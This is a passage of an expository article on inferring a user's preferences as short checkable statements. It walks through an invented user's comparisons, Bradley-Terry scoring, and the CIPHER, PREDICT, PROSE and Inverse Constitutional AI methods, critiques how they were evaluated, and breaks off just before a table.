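# Splitting a user's inferred preferences into short, checkable statements

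## Written preference profiles and how they are tested

A written preference profile is a short, plain-language description of what one person likes and dislikes in a language model's answers. Developers mostly train these models towards what people like on average, but some users want only the answer while others also want the reasons. A profile adapts the model to a single user without retraining it. The system collects evidence of the user's preferences, a language model writes down what that evidence suggests, and the system adds the text to the prompt the next time the user asks for something.

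*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as two functions. The first turns a user's signals s into a representation of what the user likes, z = f(s). The second takes a new prompt x together with z and produces an answer, y = g(x, z). The signals may be comparisons (records of two responses to the same prompt and which one the user chose), the user's edits to a draft, or texts the user wrote alone. If z is plain text, almost any language model can serve as g, and the user can read z too. The profile z can also guide a prediction instead of an answer. The model that reads it is then either a reward model, which scores responses by how much a person would probably like them, or an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide which of two responses is better.

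Profiles come in two main forms. A persona paragraph describes the user in connected prose. A list of preference statements splits that description into short sentences, each about one thing and true or false of the user by itself. It is an open question whether the list predicts the user's choices better than the paragraph does, and a separate one whether people can inspect and correct it more easily.

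### An invented user

Suppose that a user named Ruth has made three comparisons.

| | Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? | 60 words. Four numbered steps with quantities, such as a teaspoon of dish soap in a cup of cold water. | 210 words. Opens with effusive sympathy, explains why wine stains, recommends buying a carpet cleaner. | A |
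| 2 | My phone is four years old and the screen is cracked. What should I do? | 90 words. Effusive, with emojis. Recommends a new phone and praises its features. | 95 words. Matter-of-fact. Recommends a new screen and gives the price of the repair and of a new phone. | B |
| 3 | Should my brother and I move our father into a care home? | 230 words. Matter-of-fact. Gives reasons for and against and leaves the decision to the family. | 80 words. Matter-of-fact. Recommends the move and gives one reason for it. | A |

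A system might write this persona paragraph about her:

> Ruth is practical and thrifty. She likes a matter-of-fact tone and answers she can read in half a minute. She wants exact figures rather than general advice, and she prefers repairing things to replacing them. On personal decisions, she wants to hear the reasons on both sides.

Or it might write five preference statements, on tone, length, detail and (the last two) values:

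1. Prefers a matter-of-fact tone to an effusive one.
2. Prefers answers under 100 words.
3. Prefers exact figures to general advice.
4. Prefers repairing a thing to replacing it.
5. Prefers to hear the reasons on both sides of a personal decision.

Anyone can check a statement against the record. Statement 2 agrees with the first comparison, has no bearing on the second, where both answers are short, and conflicts with the third. The paragraph makes much the same claim about length, but a reader has to find that claim before testing it, and Ruth could agree with half of the paragraph and reject the rest. A list of compound preferences has the same problem. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, give the example "write a tweet with emojis and alliterations". A text with emojis but no alliteration neither confirms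 nor refutes that preference. *PREDICT* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, gives this as a reason for splitting preferences, because separate components remove ambiguity when the system checks them.

### Why one choice leaves the reason open

Ruth's first comparison is less informative than it looks. Answer A is shorter and has numbered steps, exact quantities, no sympathy and nothing to buy. Any one of these features, or several together, could have led to the same choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates this attribution problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the small classes and the liberal arts mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A standard statistical model of choice lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally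 plausible cause.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, list scarce data and attribution among the main difficulties of personalizing reward models. A system often has only 5 to 15 comparisons per user, and a user's choice alone does not show whether they preferred an answer for its content or its presentation.

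Objective errors in an answer make a user's preferences even harder to infer. If answer B had told Ruth to use hot water, which can shrink wool, she might have rejected it only because the advice was bad. Seo and Lee (2026), in *P-CHECK*, warn that human comparisons often mix objective errors with personal dislikes, so a system meant to learn one user's taste ends up with a description of good answers in general.

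More comparisons help if they vary the features that could explain a choice. In her third comparison, Ruth chooses the longer answer. This weakens the idea that length decided her first choice but doesn't rule it out, because she may want short answers about carpets and long ones about her father.

### From a profile to a predicted choice

Most work on comparisons uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score u, often called its utility, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

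P(a chosen over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these percentages unchanged.

The formula makes an assumption about people that can be false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula fits a set of choices exactly when each response can be given a positive strength such that the odds of choosing a over b equal the ratio of a's strength to b's. A user who tends to choose a over b, b over c and c over a breaks this condition, because a would have to be stronger than b, b stronger than c, and c stronger than a. Fitting the formula to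 this user's choices still produces scores, but they describe the nearest set of preferences that meets the condition, with the pairs that occur most often in the data counting most.

The formula does not determine where u comes from. With a list of preference statements the simplest answer is a weighted sum:

u(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a).

Here sₖ(a) is a score for how well response a fits statement k, and wₖ is the weight given to that statement. In Seo and Lee's version, an LLM judge scores a response from 1 to 10 on each item of a checklist, and the system takes a weighted sum of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues also use a weighted sum, over a small set of named dimensions.

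In Ruth's example, a response scores +1 if it fits a statement, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if the statement doesn't apply, and every statement has a weight of 0.5. In the first comparison, answer A fits the statements on tone, length and figures, for a total of 1.5, and answer B goes against all three, for a total of −1.5. This three-point lead gives A a 95% chance of being chosen, and Ruth did choose it. In the third comparison, A's gain for giving both sides cancels its loss on length, so the totals are equal and each answer has a 50% chance. Raising the weight of statement 5 from 0.5 to 1 puts A one point ahead and raises its chance to 73%.

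The weights can be changed to fit the awkward case, though perhaps for the wrong reason. In the additive form, each preference has a fixed weight, whatever the prompt and whatever else the response contains. The new weights therefore predict that Ruth would prefer a short answer about the care home that gave both sides to a long one that did the same. If she wants brevity only in practical matters, that prediction is wrong, and no single weight for length can correct it.

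Real users' preferences may well shift with the topic. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes a user who chose a recipe in structured steps when the prompt was about lasagne, and flowing prose when it was about last-minute study tips. The example is suggestive but weak, because the rejected lasagne answer said little more than that many good recipes exist. The user may have wanted a recipe, whatever its format, so the attribution problem applies to evidence about shifting preferences too.

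Statements can also overlap. Yu and colleagues note that directness and concision often occur together, so a list that scores them separately can count the same quality twice unless the weights correct for it. A system can avoid adding up separate scores by giving the whole list to an LLM judge, as systems already do with a persona paragraph. The judge may then treat length differently for carpets and for care homes, but nobody can calculate how much each statement contributed to the prediction.

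### Three outcomes that researchers measure

Held-out accuracy is the share of a user's choices that are predicted correctly, counting only comparisons that were not used to infer the user's preferences. If Ruth had made ten comparisons, a system could write her profile from seven and predict her choices in the other three. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Three predictions are too few to measure accuracy for one person, so researchers pool the results of many users.

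Other experiments measure the quality of text written for the user. The system uses the profile to write an email or an answer, and the user or an LLM judge rates it. Still others measure how similar the inferred profile is to a known true one, usually by simulating a user whose preferences the researchers wrote themselves. None of these measures whether a person can find and fix a mistake in a profile, which takes a separate experiment with people.

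Text quality can improve without the inferred profile becoming more accurate. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured both, with the language model GPT-4o standing in for the users. They tested CIPHER, an earlier method that infers a description of the user's preferences, and a close equivalent with better prompts. The two methods' profiles were about equally similar to the true ones, scoring 1.44 and 1.34 on a scale where the true profile itself scored 3.87. But text quality, on a scale from −2 to +2, rose from 0.14 with CIPHER to 0.74 with the better prompts. Using in-context examples, where the user's past texts are placed directly in the prompt, raised text quality to 1.37 without a written profile.

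A profile can also match what a user says they want without helping to predict their choices. Ryan and colleagues used PRISM, a data set in which people compared chatbot answers and wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. An LLM judge matched the personas from the largest model to their own users' wishes in 56.1% of cases, compared with 46 to 47% for random pairings, so the personas captured something about what users wanted. Yet that model predicted 53.8% of choices when given only the persona and 54.4% when given no profile. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the persona made no measurable difference to prediction.

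In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six reward models by their accuracy on comparisons, and then by the quality of the text they led a small language model to produce. On two existing sets of personal comparisons, the rank correlation between the two orders was between 0.03 and 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On their own benchmark it was 0.26 or 0.37, depending on how the reward model steered the writing. They treat these higher correlations as a strong link, which seems too generous because, with six models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The reward models also worked without any user profile, and an LLM judge rated the text. The results are a reason not to take a gain in accuracy as evidence of better writing, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

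### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To test whether the form of a profile matters, an experiment should change only the form. The two versions should contain the same information at about the same length, the same model should read both, and each should appear in the prompt with the same past examples, or both with none.

Ruth's paragraph and her list of statements are hard to compare fairly because they differ in length and content. The paragraph has 51 words and the list has 38. The paragraph describes her as practical and thrifty, which no statement in the list does, and it gives her limit as half a minute of reading, while the list gives it as 100 words. If the paragraph predicted her choices better, those two adjectives might be the reason.

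Published comparisons of lists and personas tend to vary much more than the format. Seo and Lee gave LLM judges either a persona or a checklist, both written with knowledge of users' actual choices, and found that the checklist helped a good deal and the persona only a little. But the checklist was specific to the question, while the persona described the user in general, so the advantage may come from the list form, the closer fit to the question, or both. One of Ryan and colleagues' baselines is a running list of one to five insights per conversation, but it differs from their persona in how the model produced it as well as in how it reads.

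Chen and colleagues trained a model to write more useful summaries of users, and the summaries became shorter even though nothing in the training penalised length. Comparing summaries from before and after training therefore also means comparing longer summaries with shorter ones.

The choice of model can change which method scores higher. Averaged over four language models, the full method of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, which infers a written profile and then writes from it, scored 1.07 for text quality, against 1.37 for in-context examples. With GPT-4o alone, the full method scored slightly higher, at 1.35 against 1.32. Because the same model did both steps, the scores don't show which step improved.

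Examples in the prompt can completely hide the effect of the profile. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the largest model's accuracy was 54.4% with neither the persona nor the examples, 57.0% with both, and 57.8% with the examples alone.

When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the components of a profile by length, instead of keeping the order in which the model wrote them, performance fell by 11% on average. To test Ruth's profile, a careful experimenter would therefore run the five statements in several orders, and would also run a version that joins them into one block of text, adding only connecting words.

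## Splitting and checking descriptions of writing style: PREDICT and PROSE

The most direct test of splitting a profile comes from research on writing assistants, in which a language model drafts emails and summaries and tries to learn one person's style. The first system, CIPHER (April 2024), wrote a single description for each text that the user had edited. PREDICT (October 2024) built on it by breaking descriptions into preference statements and checking each statement against the user's other texts. PROSE, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, kept both steps and tried them with more models. All three ran on models from 2023 and 2024, mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their scores may not hold for current models.

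### CIPHER: one description for each edit

People who dislike a draft often simply correct it, because that is easier than working out a better prompt. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat these corrections as free evidence of what the user wanted. Their system, CIPHER, handles a request for a summary as follows:

1. It converts the article into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content, and finds the earlier articles with the most similar vectors. The experiments used either the closest one or the closest five.
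2. Each earlier article has a description of the user's preferences stored with it. If CIPHER has found several, a language model merges them into one.
3. The model writes the summary with this description in the prompt.
4. The user edits the summary or leaves it alone.
5. After a substantial edit, the model writes a new description that explains the changes. After a trivial edit, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used, because a model that has almost no changes to explain would conclude that the user has no preferences.
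6. CIPHER stores the description with the article's vector.

The first step lets one user have different preferences for different kinds of text. To test this, Gao and colleagues built PRELUDE, a set of writing tasks in which GPT-4 plays the user. The simulated user has a separate set of preferences for each of five sources of articles and four sources of notes for emails. It rewrites a draft only if it judges the draft unacceptable. The main measure is edit distance, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

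Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two simpler systems used one description for all sources. On summaries, their total edit distances were about 58,000 and 65,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for the assistant that learned nothing, which suggests that a wrong description can make more work for a user than no description.

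Each of CIPHER's descriptions combined several preferences, and errors could stay in them for a long time. In round 193, one description for abstracts of scientific papers was "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis." For abstracts, the simulated user wanted emojis, the style of a tweet, simple English, an inquisitive tone and some foreshadowing. Bullet points were not among its preferences, but a description from round 20 already included them. CIPHER had no step for testing the bullet points separately from the emojis.

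Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of texts, one by CIPHER and one by a model with the user's past edits in its prompt, and preferred CIPHER's text in 73.3% of the pairs. In the second, three other people edited texts to fit a preference that the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of texts written from the true description. None of these people was the user whose style CIPHER had learned. Users could in principle read and change the descriptions, but nobody did so in these experiments.

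### Learning from texts the user writes alone

Edits are imperfect evidence of a user's preferences, because the draft influences the person who corrects it. *PREDICT* illustrates this with a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The assistant drafts the summary as questions and answers because it has wrongly inferred that the user likes that format, when the user actually wants a style for young children. GPT-4o, playing this user, makes the wording more childlike but leaves all the questions in place. When it writes the same summary from scratch, it includes no questions. The same thing may have happened with CIPHER's bullet points, since a user who corrects a bulleted draft may well keep the bullets.

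PREDICT and PROSE therefore learn from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft. Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel writes announcements for a sailing club, and the system already has two of them. He now writes a third from his notes about a regatta.

The system first retrieves up to five of Daniel's earlier announcements in PREDICT, or up to three in PROSE, along with the preference statements stored with them. A language model merges duplicate statements to form the current profile. The model then writes its own announcement from this profile and the regatta notes, compares it with Daniel's, and revises the profile to account for the differences. The prompt's instructions are to make as few changes as possible and not to soften a preference already in the profile.

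The revised profile may still be wrong, so the model writes another draft from it and compares that draft with Daniel's text. This iterative refinement accounts for much of the computation in both systems. It ends when the draft matches Daniel's text or the system reaches its limit, three revisions in PREDICT and five in the PROSE experiments. PROSE also stops if a revision leaves the profile unchanged.

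The drafts ease the attribution problem. Daniel's text and the model's draft come from the same notes, so they differ little in subject matter. They also shouldn't differ on preferences the profile has already captured. If both texts contain emojis, the model can ignore emojis and look for what is still missing. When several differences remain, the attribution is still somewhat ambiguous.

After the last revision, the model splits the profile into short statements. PROSE collects statements from every version of the profile, so a good statement that a later revision deleted can still be considered. An LLM judge then tests each statement against Daniel's earlier announcements, and the system stores the passing statements for his next request.

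### The rule for dropping a statement

The judge reads one statement and one of the user's texts, and decides whether the text strongly confirms the statement, somewhat confirms it, is neutral, somewhat contradicts it or strongly contradicts it. These verdicts become scores from +2 to −2. For a statement p and m past texts w₁ to wₘ, the system takes the mean:

v(p) = (s(p, w₁) + s(p, w₂) + … + s(p, wₘ)) / m

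The system drops p if v(p) is below a threshold. *PREDICT* sets the threshold at 0.25 and requires scores from at least two texts before dropping p, in case one of the judge's verdicts is a fluke. Other systems run a similar test on comparisons, counting how often a statement favours the response that the user chose.

Suppose Daniel likes emojis but not alliteration, and the system has three of his announcements to check against. The scores in this table are invented.

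| Statement | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean | At a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emojis | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Stays |
| Use alliteration | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 | Goes |
| Use emojis and alliteration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Stays |

The two statements are easy to tell apart when they are tested separately. The compound is harder to judge because all three texts support half of it. With a mean of 0.33, the compound is kept, and the assistant continues to add alliteration to Daniel's announcements. If the threshold were 0.5, the system would drop the whole compound and lose the emoji preference as well.

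A score of 0 counts against a statement because the threshold is above zero, which is a problem for preferences that only matter occasionally. Ruth's preference for hearing both sides of a personal decision has nothing to do with carpets or phones, so three of her past prompts might produce scores of 2, 0 and 0. The mean of 0.67 passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used both thresholds in PROSE, 0.5 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 for the larger of two Qwen2.5 models, after trying several values for each model. Retrieving only similar texts should protect such preferences, if the system has enough of them.

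### The PLUME benchmark

The same researchers replaced PRELUDE with a new benchmark, PLUME, partly because edit distance is an unreliable measure of style. In *PREDICT*, they had GPT-4o summarize the hot dog article twice as a haiku and once as a single short sentence. The edit distance between the two haikus was 17 tokens, while the distance between one of them and the plain sentence was only 16. PRELUDE's preferences were also a poor test. Several of them, such as "clear", describe what a language model does without being told, and four of the five sets for summaries included a preference for something short, brief or concise.

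PLUME has nine simulated users, five who write summaries and four who write emails. Each has four preferences, which the researchers chose to be distinct from one another and from a model's normal style. For instance, the user who summarizes news articles wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o plays the users, writes five texts for each, and is instructed to emphasize the preferences heavily. The assistant is always told which user it is writing for, so it doesn't have to work out which preferences apply.

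The main score is the per preference-component match, or PPCM. GPT-4o reads the assistant's text and scores it from −2 to +2 on each of the user's true preferences, and PPCM is the mean of these scores:

PPCM(y) = (J(y, p₁) + J(y, p₂) + … + J(y, pₙ)) / n

Here y is the text, p₁ to pₙ are the true preferences and J is the judge's score. If a news summary scores 2 for its clear steps, 2 for its children's book style, 1 for a weak simile and −1 for always using "and" instead of an ampersand, its PPCM is 1.

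The researchers tested PPCM by giving an assistant every possible subset of a user's true preferences. A good measure of text quality should rise as the assistant knows more of them. PPCM correlated at 0.76 with the similarity between the subset and the full set. For the two measures Gao and colleagues used in PRELUDE, the strength of this correlation was only 0.35.

PPCM checks whether the true preferences appear in the text and ignores anything else the assistant has added. An email that met all four preferences but ended with an unwanted poem could get full marks, so a profile may contain many false statements without losing points. GPT-4o also both writes the users' texts and judges the assistant's, and in the main PREDICT experiments it infers the profile too. PLUME's combinations include an encyclopedia article written as a rhyming screenplay, which few people would want. Preferences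 this conspicuous are probably easier to detect than Ruth's taste for a matter-of-fact tone.

### Split statements against compound ones

*PREDICT* compares the full system with a version that skips the splitting step, so its preferences stay compound. It reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| | Split | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality, summaries (PPCM) | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
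| Text quality, emails (PPCM) | 1.10 ± 0.10 | 1.09 ± 0.28 |
| Match with the true profile, summaries (BERTScore) | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
| Match with the true profile, emails (BERTScore) | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |

Splitting preferences made almost no difference to the average quality of the text. PPCM ranged from −1.49 with no profile to 1.68 with the true profile for summaries, and from −1.07 to 1.84 for emails. The differences of 0.03 and 0.01 between split and compound preferences are negligible against these ranges of about three points.

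The split version did vary less between runs and match the true profile more closely. The researchers suggest that splitting involves a trade-off. Separate statements make the results more consistent, but they stop the model from using richer preferences with several facets. Compound preferences allow that richness, but when one contains an error, the system can hardly isolate it, so it either keeps the error or discards the whole compound. This is a hypothesis about the scores, and the researchers say that the trade-off needs more work.

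The evidence for greater consistency is weak. With five runs of each version, one variance would have to be about 9.6 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, but the actual ratios are 4.7 for summaries and 7.8 for emails. Results from other versions of PREDICT varied a good deal even though those versions apparently split their preferences too. One that revised the profile several times against a single draft had standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.27, about the same as the compound version. So splitting can't be enough to make the results stable, and the full system's low spread may be partly luck.

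The closer match with the true profile is a clearer result, but it is hard to interpret. BERTScore uses a language model's representation of words to measure how similar two texts are. PLUME's true profiles are lists of short commands, such as "use emojis", so a split profile may score higher partly because it is also a list of short commands. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that inferred its statements from the user's text alone, with no draft for comparison, scored only 0.17 and 0.16. The researchers warn that two differently worded preferences can produce much the same text, and they treat PPCM as the more important measure.

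The experiment also changed the content of the profile along with its form. Without the splitting step, the judge checks compound preferences instead of single statements, so different preferences survive, and the model merges and follows a different profile. Neither version of the profile was a persona paragraph. PPCM measures text quality, and nobody chose between two responses, so the experiment has no held-out accuracy and doesn't show whether split statements predict a user's choices better.

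A second environment in *PREDICT* comes closer to predicting choices. In PICK UP, a simulated user walks across a five-by-five grid and collects coloured shapes. The user likes one colour and one shape, dislikes another colour and another shape, and is indifferent to the rest. If the user picks up a red square, the reason could be its colour or its shape, and only further choices can show which. The system infers statements such as "likes red", and a planning program follows them on new grids. The planner can only handle single statements, so the researchers could not test compound statements there.

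No one appears to have repeated the splitting test since the original experiment with GPT-4o. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues kept the splitting step in PROSE but did not test what it contributed. Some later work does not require splitting. PREFINE, the system in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), stores and revises hypotheses about a user for an assistant that operates software tools. One hypothesis can contain several constraints.

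### What revision and verification add

The PROSE experiments tested the other steps more thoroughly than the PREDICT experiments had, using Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 72 billion parameters), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built the system up in stages and measured text quality at each stage. The scores below are averages over the four models and both tasks, and range from −1.00 with no profile to 1.83 with the true profile.

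| What the model used to infer the profile | PPCM |
|---|---|
| The user's text alone | 0.65 |
| The user's text and one draft | 0.76 |
| The same draft, with repeated revision of the profile | 0.98 |
| A new draft after each revision (full PROSE) | 1.07 |
| Full PROSE without verification | 1.02 |

The first four rows show the effect of iterative refinement, which added 0.42 points in total, or 14.8% of the distance between no profile and the true one. More than half of that came from letting the model revise the profile several times. The weakest model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, gained most. Its average over the two tasks rose from 0.07 to 0.67, while GPT-4o's rose from about 1.04 to 1.35. Stronger models may need fewer attempts to find the same preferences, which would make the gain smaller today, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

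Revision also made the profiles longer. For emails, the profiles from the larger Qwen model grew from 353 characters to 829 when it could revise them repeatedly. A profile with more statements is more likely to include a true preference, and PPCM doesn't penalize false ones. Some of the 14.8% may therefore come from listing more possibilities rather than inferring the user's preferences more accurately.

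Verification, the step where splitting matters most, added very little. It raised PPCM by 1.7% of the range and similarity to the true profile by 1.5%. PPCM rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, but the average gain of 0.05 is no larger than the standard error of either score.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues looked through the records to find out why. The judge did remove bad statements, mostly of two sorts. Some described the model's normal behaviour, such as "be concise and direct", so removing them changed nothing. Others fitted only one of the user's texts, such as "include personal details about characters", and the model tended to ignore them when writing about something else. Few of the discarded statements contradicted a true preference. Removing harmless errors barely raises the score on a benchmark that only checks whether the true preferences are present.

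PICK UP offers a partial comparison because false statements can lose points there. An agent that wrongly believes the user likes squares will collect squares and lose points for the ones the user dislikes. Verification raised the average score in PICK UP from 1.25 to 1.40, a gain of 7.0% of the range, compared with 1.6% for PREDICT's summaries and 5.2% for its emails. This fits the explanation, although the standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.15 are as large as the gain.

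Verification may help a human reader more than it helps the model. For summaries, it shortened the larger Qwen model's profiles from an average of 937 characters to 628, and GPT-4o's from 490 to 447. Someone who wants to correct a profile therefore has less to read and fewer empty statements to sort through. However, nobody in these experiments read the profiles to correct them, so this benefit is still an assumption.

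The judge also made mistakes, some of them because statements were not fully split. One simulated user wanted rhetorical questions, and the model inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". The user's texts were full of them, so the judge rejected the whole statement because of "sparingly", and the correct preference for rhetorical questions was lost. Many statements in PROSE were still compound after the splitting step. One combined character interactions, informal dialogue and rhyming couplets, for a user whose true preference was a rhyming structure.

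When the researchers sorted PROSE's statements by length, its performance fell by 11%, several times the gain from verification. They conclude that a profile works best in the model's own words and order. That is awkward because the method's appeal is that people can rearrange and rewrite the list.

Checking the descriptions takes a lot of computation. The full system used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens and generated 6.07 times as many tokens as a version that inferred the profile in one step without verifying it. Both papers report these same figures, but PROSE allows more revisions than PREDICT, so the figures may apply only to PREDICT, the earlier system. The extra computation happens when the system learns from a new text. Writing from an existing profile takes about a tenth of the prompt tokens that in-context examples need.

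### "Write in the style of a tweet"

In-context examples remained the stronger method on many of PLUME's tasks. *PREDICT* did better than examples for users whose preferences were about tone, such as intensely emotional or sharply critical writing. Examples did better for users who wanted a particular form, especially a screenplay. PROSE showed the same division, and its main failure was on the tweet format.

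Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reproduce five successive versions of one profile. The simulated user wanted the style of a tweet, a third-person narrative, rhetorical questions, and capitals for emphasis. None of the five versions used the word "tweet". The first included the questions and capitals, but in place of the tweet style it listed concision, symbols or emojis, and a focus on emotional impact. The second added hashtags. The third limited the emojis and allowed one or two hashtags, the fourth brought emojis back for emphasis, and the fifth specified fewer of them.

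Each of these statements is roughly true of tweets, and a judge would find support for most of them in the user's texts, so verification can't fix the profile. A writer who follows all of them may still produce a short paragraph with a hashtag at the end, because the statements leave out the form that connects them. An example of the user's writing shows that form.

In the published revisions, the model described the tweet as separate features from its first attempt, before the splitting step, so splitting doesn't explain the failure. The compound version of PREDICT also had difficulty with summaries, scoring 0.81, well below the 1.07 for in-context examples. A short statement can express the idea, since "Write in the style of a tweet" is itself one of PLUME's true preferences. When the researchers gave the models the true lists, text quality for summaries reached 1.71. The problem was inference,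 because the models identified individual features of a tweet but did not infer the form. For another user, however, the profile mentioned a podcast or broadcast format by the second revision.

Adding the written profile to in-context examples helped with emails but not with summaries. For emails, where most preferences concern tone and wording, PROSE with examples averaged 1.65, against 1.39 for the examples alone. For summaries, where every user wants a particular structure or genre that the examples already show, the scores were 1.34 and 1.35.

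In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied steering vectors to PLUME's preferences. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, and adding it while the model writes pushes the text towards one trait. In two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the tweet style, the screenplay style, rhyme and the question-and-answer structure were among the ten hardest traits to produce. The models produced the tweet style much more successfully when writing PLUME's summaries than when answering the short questions used to build the vectors, so the difficulty depends on the task as well as the trait.

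Subbiah and colleagues also found that traits interfered with one another. Applying two vectors together lowered the expression of each trait by 16 to 40 points out of 100 on average, and with four vectors most methods produced a PPCM of zero or less. Written statements seem much easier to combine. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave the same small Qwen model a user's four true preferences in words, it scored 1.75 for summaries and 1.95 for emails. The two studies had different set-ups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the problem comes from adding vectors together rather than from the number of preferences.

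### Tests with people

PLUME's users are simulated, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked 16 people to compare texts in pairs. The texts came from four of the sets of preferences, two for emails and two for summaries, with 20 pairs for each comparison of methods. The method the paper calls "PLUME+ICL" won 69.4% of the time against in-context examples and 91.8% against CIPHER. PLUME is the benchmark, so the name almost certainly refers to PROSE with in-context examples.

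The 69.4% is the more useful figure. Both sides had the user's past texts in the prompt and only one had a written profile, so it is evidence that the profile improved the writing. CIPHER had no examples in its prompt, so the 91.8% combines the effect of the examples with the effect of a better profile. Neither figure measures the effect of splitting. The participants were also judging texts for invented users, whereas a real user would know whether a text sounded like their own writing.

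In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the CIPHER experiment twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 human participants, who each edited ten summaries for either children or busy managers. One system kept a list of inferred preferences and updated it after each edit. Another put the last five pairs of drafts and edits in the prompt, and a third did not learn from the edits.

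With the simulated user, both learning systems beat the third after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, only the running list improved between the first summary and the last. This is limited evidence for written preferences because only eight people used the list, and Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call it the better method. Everyone in that group seemed to have edited by cutting whole sentences and rewording very little, which may have been due to fatigue. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the 64 people who finished the task, because they had worked too fast or left the first summary unchanged, and the list group lost the most people. The study is not a faithful replication of CIPHER, and its systems did not split or verify preferences as PREDICT does.

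Its clearest finding is that GPT-4o, which simulates the users, edits differently from people. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o's vocabulary was less varied. A system that has learned only from GPT-4o's edits may therefore be adapting to habits that people don't share.

One inferred preference had a fault that splitting and the judge might both miss. After a participant cut a summary heavily, the model recorded that "the user shortened the summary significantly." The statement was short, true and about one thing, but later summaries got no shorter because it described the edit without giving the old or new length. Ruth's "prefers answers under 100 words" gives the model a length to aim for in its next answer.

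## Testing each statement on every past choice: Inverse Constitutional AI

PREDICT and PROSE test a preference statement against texts that the user wrote. Comparisons allow a stricter test, because each one also contains a response that the user turned down. A system can ask which of the two responses fits the statement better and then see whether the user chose it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, built a method (ICAI for short) around this test. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the list:

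choose c to maximize agreement(p, M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p is the set of recorded choices, c is a list of statements, and M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which p and M(c) match. The limit of n statements keeps the list a summary, since a longer list could have one statement for each comparison. The formula doesn't require the statements to be the user's actual reasons or to predict choices the user hasn't made yet.

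### The five steps

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, sees which response the user chose, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. By default it does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that select bad responses, because some people's choices go against a model's idea of a good answer.
2. The system converts the candidate rules into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters.
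3. It keeps one candidate from each cluster, picked at random.
4. An LLM judge reads every comparison without seeing the user's choice. For each candidate it votes for response A, for response B, or for neither if the rule doesn't apply.
5. The system counts how often each candidate's votes match the user's choices. It drops candidates that don't help and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

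To predict a choice, an LLM judge reads the final list along with the two responses.

A candidate based on a single comparison can be far too narrow. When Henneking and Beger ran the method for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), one rule favoured the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The later steps can drop such a rule but can't reword it, and the random pick in step 3 may keep it instead of a better one. Henneking and Beger therefore prompt for more general rules and keep the candidate nearest the centre of each cluster. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called ICAI+, which discards weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones using examples of comparisons where they succeeded and failed.

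### Votes on Ruth's choices

This table applies the fourth step to Ruth's five statements. "For" means that the judge's vote matches her choice.

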